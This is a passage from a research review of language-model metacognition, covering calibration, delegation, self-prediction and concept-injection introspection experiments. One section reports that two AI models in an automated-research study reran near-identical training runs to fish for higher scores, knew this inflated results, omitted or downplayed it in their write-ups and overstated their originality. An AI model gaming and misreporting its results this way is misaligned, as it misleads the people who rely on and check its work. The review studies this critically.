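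These abilities rarely helped the team. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves instead of delegating them. Several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, even though they had been better than average at those. So part of the failure came from how the models used the information they had.

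The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Suppose the model answered "1892" to the Schumann question in the earlier test. It then gets the question again and is told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. When asked for a different answer, it has to work out that it would have said 1892 and avoid it.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed. To control for this, Ackerman told them in one condition that their response had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control condition and 60% in the game, it has achieved 40 of the 80 percentage points of improvement available, or half. No model achieved more than about half of the available improvement.

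Ackerman also checked whether models were using simpler strategies, such as choosing at random or picking an implausible option. Among the 12 model versions with usable probabilities, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 failed one check because their choices became more random in the game. Claude 3 Haiku showed no reliable improvement over the control condition.

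The models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure in the earlier test. This fits poorly with the idea that they predicted their own answers, because a firm answer should be easier to predict and avoid. Being told that they were wrong may instead have made them abandon answers they were unsure of. But the three GPT models' choices did not become more random, which is some evidence against this explanation.

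### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery covers newer models and more kinds of task. It has 524 questions on six tasks, including learning the rules of an invented world, understanding what other people believe and comparing the sizes of numbers. On five tasks, the model answers, then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet that it is right. The main measure is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, so a model that keeps all its answers or withdraws them all scores zero.

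Cacioli tested 20 models once each. These are some of the results, averaged over the five tasks:

| Model | Rank for accuracy | Wrong answers withdrawn minus right answers withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 39 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 32 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 28 points |
| GLM-5 | 1 | 15 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | −1 point |

Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept at least 95% of their answers, right or wrong. But DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers, even though nearly all were right. On six trick questions in the battery, 17 of the 20 models gave only wrong answers, kept them all and bet on them all.

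The exact scores deserve little weight because strong models make few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93 points on the number task, but it answered 97.7% of the 88 questions correctly, which implies only two wrong answers. Without that task, the model's average would fall from 39 points to 26.

Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted. But he also reports a correlation of 0.16 between the two, which suggests they are nearly unrelated.

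He interprets the Gemini models' behaviour as consistent with monitoring without control, but it would look the same if they weren't monitoring. Keeping every answer may also not be a mistake, because the sample questions contain no mention of a penalty for wrong answers, and under the abstention rule a model should always answer when there is no penalty.

The sixth task does tie credit to what the model chooses to do. It can answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 71 of 72 questions, which Cacioli counts as a failure to regulate itself. But it scored 0.91, so it was right on roughly nine questions in ten and had little reason to take hints. Claude Haiku 4.5, which he credits with regulating itself, took about ten hints and scored 0.80. A test of self-regulation needs questions that the model often gets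 wrong and a clear penalty for wrong answers.

### Predicting success at a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a model receives nine offers, one after another, to write a short program. For each offer, it states how likely it is to succeed and then accepts or declines. Success earns $1 and failure costs $1, so the model should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. Half of the tasks are within its ability, so accepting every offer earns nothing on average, while perfect choices earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

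Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they were more likely to solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

Experience of failure helped some models, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although its estimates were still too high and it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. Barkan and colleagues attribute the change to the model's risk aversion, which led it to decline many more offers after a modest drop in its estimates.

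Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, but that the estimates were inaccurate. This seems to contradict the experiments with stated penalties, where models failed to act on their uncertainty. The results may differ because each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, and the instructions urged it to decline when it wasn't confident. Moon cites earlier work in which models also made better choices when the decision was separate from answering the question.

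The evidence for rationality is also weaker than it sounds. Barkan and colleagues fitted a cut-off to each model's decisions after the fact, and a model that accepted every offer would fit a cut-off of zero perfectly. Most models in this experiment also received only tasks that all the models had solved or all had failed, so a model could do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general.

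In a third experiment, ten models estimated their chance of success after every step of 499 longer programming tasks. As the work progressed, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also reports overconfidence in agents on multi-step tasks.

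Some systems let an agent decide when to ask for help. If the agent's confidence rises as it works, whether or not the work is going well, the agent may be least likely to ask when it has spent the most effort on a failing approach.

### Research reports that left out known problems

A model can also recognise a problem with its work and fail to report it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

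Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the models struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were, even where their own reasoning showed which existing work they had drawn on.

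A failure to notice a problem could explain the overconfident estimates in Barkan and colleagues' experiments, but it can't fully explain the inflated scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. The write-ups left out what the transcripts showed, so a person had to check the work.

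## Whether self-reports draw on a model's internal states

Owen and Bye could compare the two models' write-ups with transcripts of their reasoning. But much of what a model computes never appears in a transcript, so a reader usually has nothing to check a self-report against.

Anthropic researchers compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations of its arithmetic with its internal computations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the cases. When the model took the square root of 0.64, multiplied it by 5 and rounded down, the steps it reported matched the steps it had used. When it added 36 and 59, it reached the right answer through several parallel mechanisms, one of which responded to sums near 92, but when asked how it had done this, it described steps it had not used.

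A model can learn from its training data how people explain addition, so it can write a convincing explanation of how it added two numbers without any information about its own processing. Similarly, if a model writes that it confused Clara Schumann's last concert with her retirement from teaching, it may just be describing a mistake that anyone would be likely to make. Even a well-calibrated confidence of 30% could be based only on how obscure the question looks.

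The usual test for privileged access is to have a second model predict the first model's behaviour from the same evidence. If the first model predicts itself better, it may be using information that the second lacks. The result matters because people hope to learn a model's beliefs and goals by asking it instead of analysing its internals, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey.

### Predicting one's own answers

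In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would answer hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might have to give the second character of the answer it would write, or say whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning first.

Untrained models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common response. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on equivalent examples of the first one's behaviour. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on datasets absent from the training:

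| | Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour | GPT-4o's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the model itself | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| Predicted by the other model | 31.8 | 36.6 |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

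In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

Binder and colleagues propose a fairly modest explanation. To predict the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally produce "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This counts as privileged access because an outsider can't do it as well, but the model needs no information about how it arrived at "Fuji". This would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

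The advantage also disappeared when the model predicted whether it would change its answer if asked "Are you sure?", which matters for self-correction. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

### A nearly identical outsider

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama may predict each other badly simply because they are very different models. A fairer test would have a nearly identical model make the predictions. Their 21 open models included versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

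The study used pairs of very similar sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, it measured how much more probability a model gave to one sentence than to the other. It also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

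Song and colleagues found that the more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. They report the same result for predicting the next word. Their control is better than Binder's, but their questions were about English rather than the model itself, so a model could answer them well from what it had learned about grammar, without drawing on its sentence probabilities.

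Newer models may have some advantage in judging their own behaviour even without fine-tuning. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks such as predicting a particular word of their next answer or identifying which of five similar questions had produced one of their responses. On average, models did better on tasks about their own behaviour than other models did on the same tasks (p = 0.021). But the other models had no training on the target's behaviour, and the comparison didn't control for similarity, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

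Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. The predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers interpret this as access to its long-term behaviour, but their analysis of Qwen3-32B suggests that asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully. The request spread Qwen's attention more widely over the dilemma, which they think led to a more careful analysis. That would tend to bring a model closer to its considered answer even if it had no information about itself.

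*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a decision. The models could then accurately report those weights, which nobody could have guessed from the question because they were random. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this information about themselves during training instead of monitoring the decision as they made it.

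### Labels taken from activations

Ji-An and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can access its own activations, using sentences that describe moral and immoral behaviour. They chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations for that sentence fell along it. The model received up to several hundred labelled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one.

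Llama-3.1-8B got better at reporting its activations when it was given more examples. It did best on the direction in its activations that separated moral from immoral sentences, and better on directions that accounted for more of the variation. Its performance remained well below the best possible, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can report only a small part of their internal activity. Models could also write sentences that moved their activations towards a requested label.

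Singh and colleagues showed that none of this requires access to activations. They trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the network processes the sentence, and it predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When they derived the direction from shuffled labels, so that it no longer tracked morality, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. A model's ability to shift its activations on request is also inconclusive, because it can do so by writing about something immoral.

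They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted whether they would rely on their own knowledge or on a false statement in the prompt. A classifier given only the names in the false statement, such as "France" and "Rome" for the claim that Rome is the capital of France, predicted this as well as the model did or better. It probably picked up on how common the names are.

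The critique removes the evidence that models have access to their internal states, but it doesn't show that they lack that access. An arbitrary direction may be one of the many that a model can't report, which would fit Ji-An and colleagues' own conclusion.

### Inserting a concept into a model's activations

Researchers can rule out clues in the text as the source of a self-report by changing the model's activations and leaving the text unchanged. Lindsey (2026) did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations partway through the network, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

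Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The 20% is for the best layer and injection strength, so it may slightly overstate the model's general ability to detect injected thoughts.

A response counted as a detection only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the concept from its own words. This happened in one trial, where the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence and then reversed its answer. Lindsey also checked whether injections made the model more likely to answer yes in general, and found no such effect on unrelated questions.

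In another experiment, closer to ordinary error-checking, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model tended to say it was intended. Its judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations and not only on the text, though the experiment also shows how easily such a judgement can be wrong.

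Two groups have since reproduced the main result in open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts, and Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500. The table gives results at favourable settings:

| Study | Model | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
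| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 54% | up to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 32% | up to 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 39% | – | 0% |

### An alarm that carries little information

The models in Lederman and Mahowald's study detected many more injections than they could identify. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed a common, concrete word. If they had partial access to the injected thought, one would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread".

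A model can report an injected thought for reasons other than having detected it. With injections at one of the layers where detection worked best, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it answered yes to either question, which is why Lederman and Mahowald think the detection is partly real. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

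Singh and colleagues tested what leads models to report an injected thought. They added a condition in which they injected nothing and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the models could also choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. So the reports may reflect any unusual state, whatever its cause.

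This test is somewhat harsh, because an obsessive prompt does change a model's activations and, as Singh and colleagues accept, a system could monitor its state without being able to tell what caused it. They couldn't test the Claude models Lindsey used. In one of his other experiments, those models could repeat a sentence word for word and separately name a concept he had injected while they read it, so they didn't simply confuse injected concepts with text.

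Macar and colleagues give the best evidence that detecting an injection relies on a specific mechanism. In Gemma, some features of the network promote the answer "No" by default. An injection activates many other features, which suppress these "No" features. When the researchers returned the "No" features to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from about 40% to 10%.

Before post-training, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Models may also be better at detecting injections than they appear. Removing the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 11% to 64%, with 7% false alarms. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen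 model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 points. A model's denial that it detects anything is therefore poor evidence that the information is missing.

But the information a model needs for such a report may be very easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a pattern into OLMo 3 32B's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations. Even on an untrained network with random parameters, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of the base model's training,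 the model was right 90% of the time.

An injection four times as large as a typical activation evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report it may not have learned to report anything subtler, such as which of two half-remembered dates influenced its answer. The finished model's accuracy also depended on the injection's position, falling to 38% when the researchers injected the pattern a few layers later.

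### How a model arrives at its stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence is a more natural test, because it doesn't require a planted thought. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model works out its confidence when someone requests it or beforehand. They mostly used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence rating. A model processes text in order, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

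Those activations already influenced the rating. Kumaran and colleagues replaced them with activations from other questions. The rating fell when the model had been less confident on the other question and rose when it had been more confident. It changed much less when confidence was similar, so the activations seem to carry information about confidence and not just the content of the answer. Preventing the model from attending to the question and answer when it produced the rating made hardly any difference, but with a short prompt, preventing it from attending to the line break changed about a fifth of the ratings.

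The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a combination of measures based on token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, instead of just reporting how easily it produced the answer.

That makes stated confidence more than an imitation of how people talk about certainty. It doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its own states, because a different model could also read the question and answer and judge how well they fit, and the study didn't test one for comparison. The richer evaluation also didn't make stated confidence better at detecting mistakes. Its AUROC was 0.71, against 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

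Smaller models' stated confidence often fails to reflect the information they have about whether their answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, although probes on the same models separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Training can bring stated confidence closer to that information, as it did when Yax and colleagues' models learned to predict their own consistency.

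### Information that a model has but doesn't report

A model may not report information it has access to. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up for Owen and Bye left out the repeated training runs, although the model had noted in its reasoning that they would inflate the results.

Training could make such omissions more common. If it rewards a model for analyses that sound careful or find nothing wrong, the model may change its analyses but not its behaviour. OpenAI tries to avoid this by rewarding a model's confessions separately, for honesty.

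A written analysis can therefore be wrong for two reasons. When adding 36 and 59, the model may have had no reportable information about its method, whereas in Sol's case the information was already in its reasoning. Better access would help only with the first problem, and better incentives only with the second. To detect either problem, a reader needs some record of what the model did, such as its tool calls or test results.

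### How far the evidence goes

The main evidence for introspection comes from experiments that inject concepts into a model's internal states. The text is the same with and without an injection, so someone who reads only the text can only guess whether one occurred. Several models detect injections at better than chance, with hardly any false alarms and no training for the task, and researchers have traced part of the mechanism. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model evaluates its answers even when nobody has asked it to. On this view, introspection is real but unreliable, and training could improve it considerably. Macar and colleagues added a single trained vector to Gemma, which raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the training, still with no false alarms.

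A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they show self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues point out that everything a language model writes depends on its internal states. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, for example, but nobody calls that introspection. A simple rule that reported tampering whenever activations grew too large would also detect injections, without representing the model's thoughts. Lindsey acknowledges that he didn't directly demonstrate that models represent their own thoughts, although he includes this in his definition of introspective awareness.

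Scepticism about self-reports seems right for the uses that matter most here. Models have some access to what they are about to write and to large disturbances in their activations, but there is little evidence that they can find out why they made an ordinary mistake. When researchers compared models with a well-informed outsider on questions about grammar or about giving in to a challenge, the models' advantage disappeared.

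### Which techniques need privileged access

Most of the four techniques can work even if a model's self-reports don't draw on its internal states. A staged prompt, for example, can improve an answer by making the model plan or write out more steps.

Introspective error analysis doesn't need privileged access either if the aim is to find and repair the error. The arithmetic in the gift-bag problem is on the page, and any competent reader could check it. Privileged access is needed when the analysis is meant to explain what happened inside the model, for example that it confused two dates. A developer who plans to change the training because of such an explanation should first test it, perhaps by checking whether the model makes the same mistake when the second date is not involved.

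A meta-agent is often designed to be separate from the solver, with its own knowledge, documents or test results, so it can help even if the solver has no access to its own internal states.

Calibration needs only a signal that correlates with correctness, and the apparent difficulty of the question may be enough. But an outsider judging difficulty will miss what is specific to a model, such as an obscure fact it happens to have learned well. Access to its own internal state would help most in such cases. That access matters even more for faithful calibration, which aims to express the model's own uncertainty. Even then, software can estimate that uncertainty by sampling several answers, and a developer who can read the activations can train a probe instead of relying on the model's reports.
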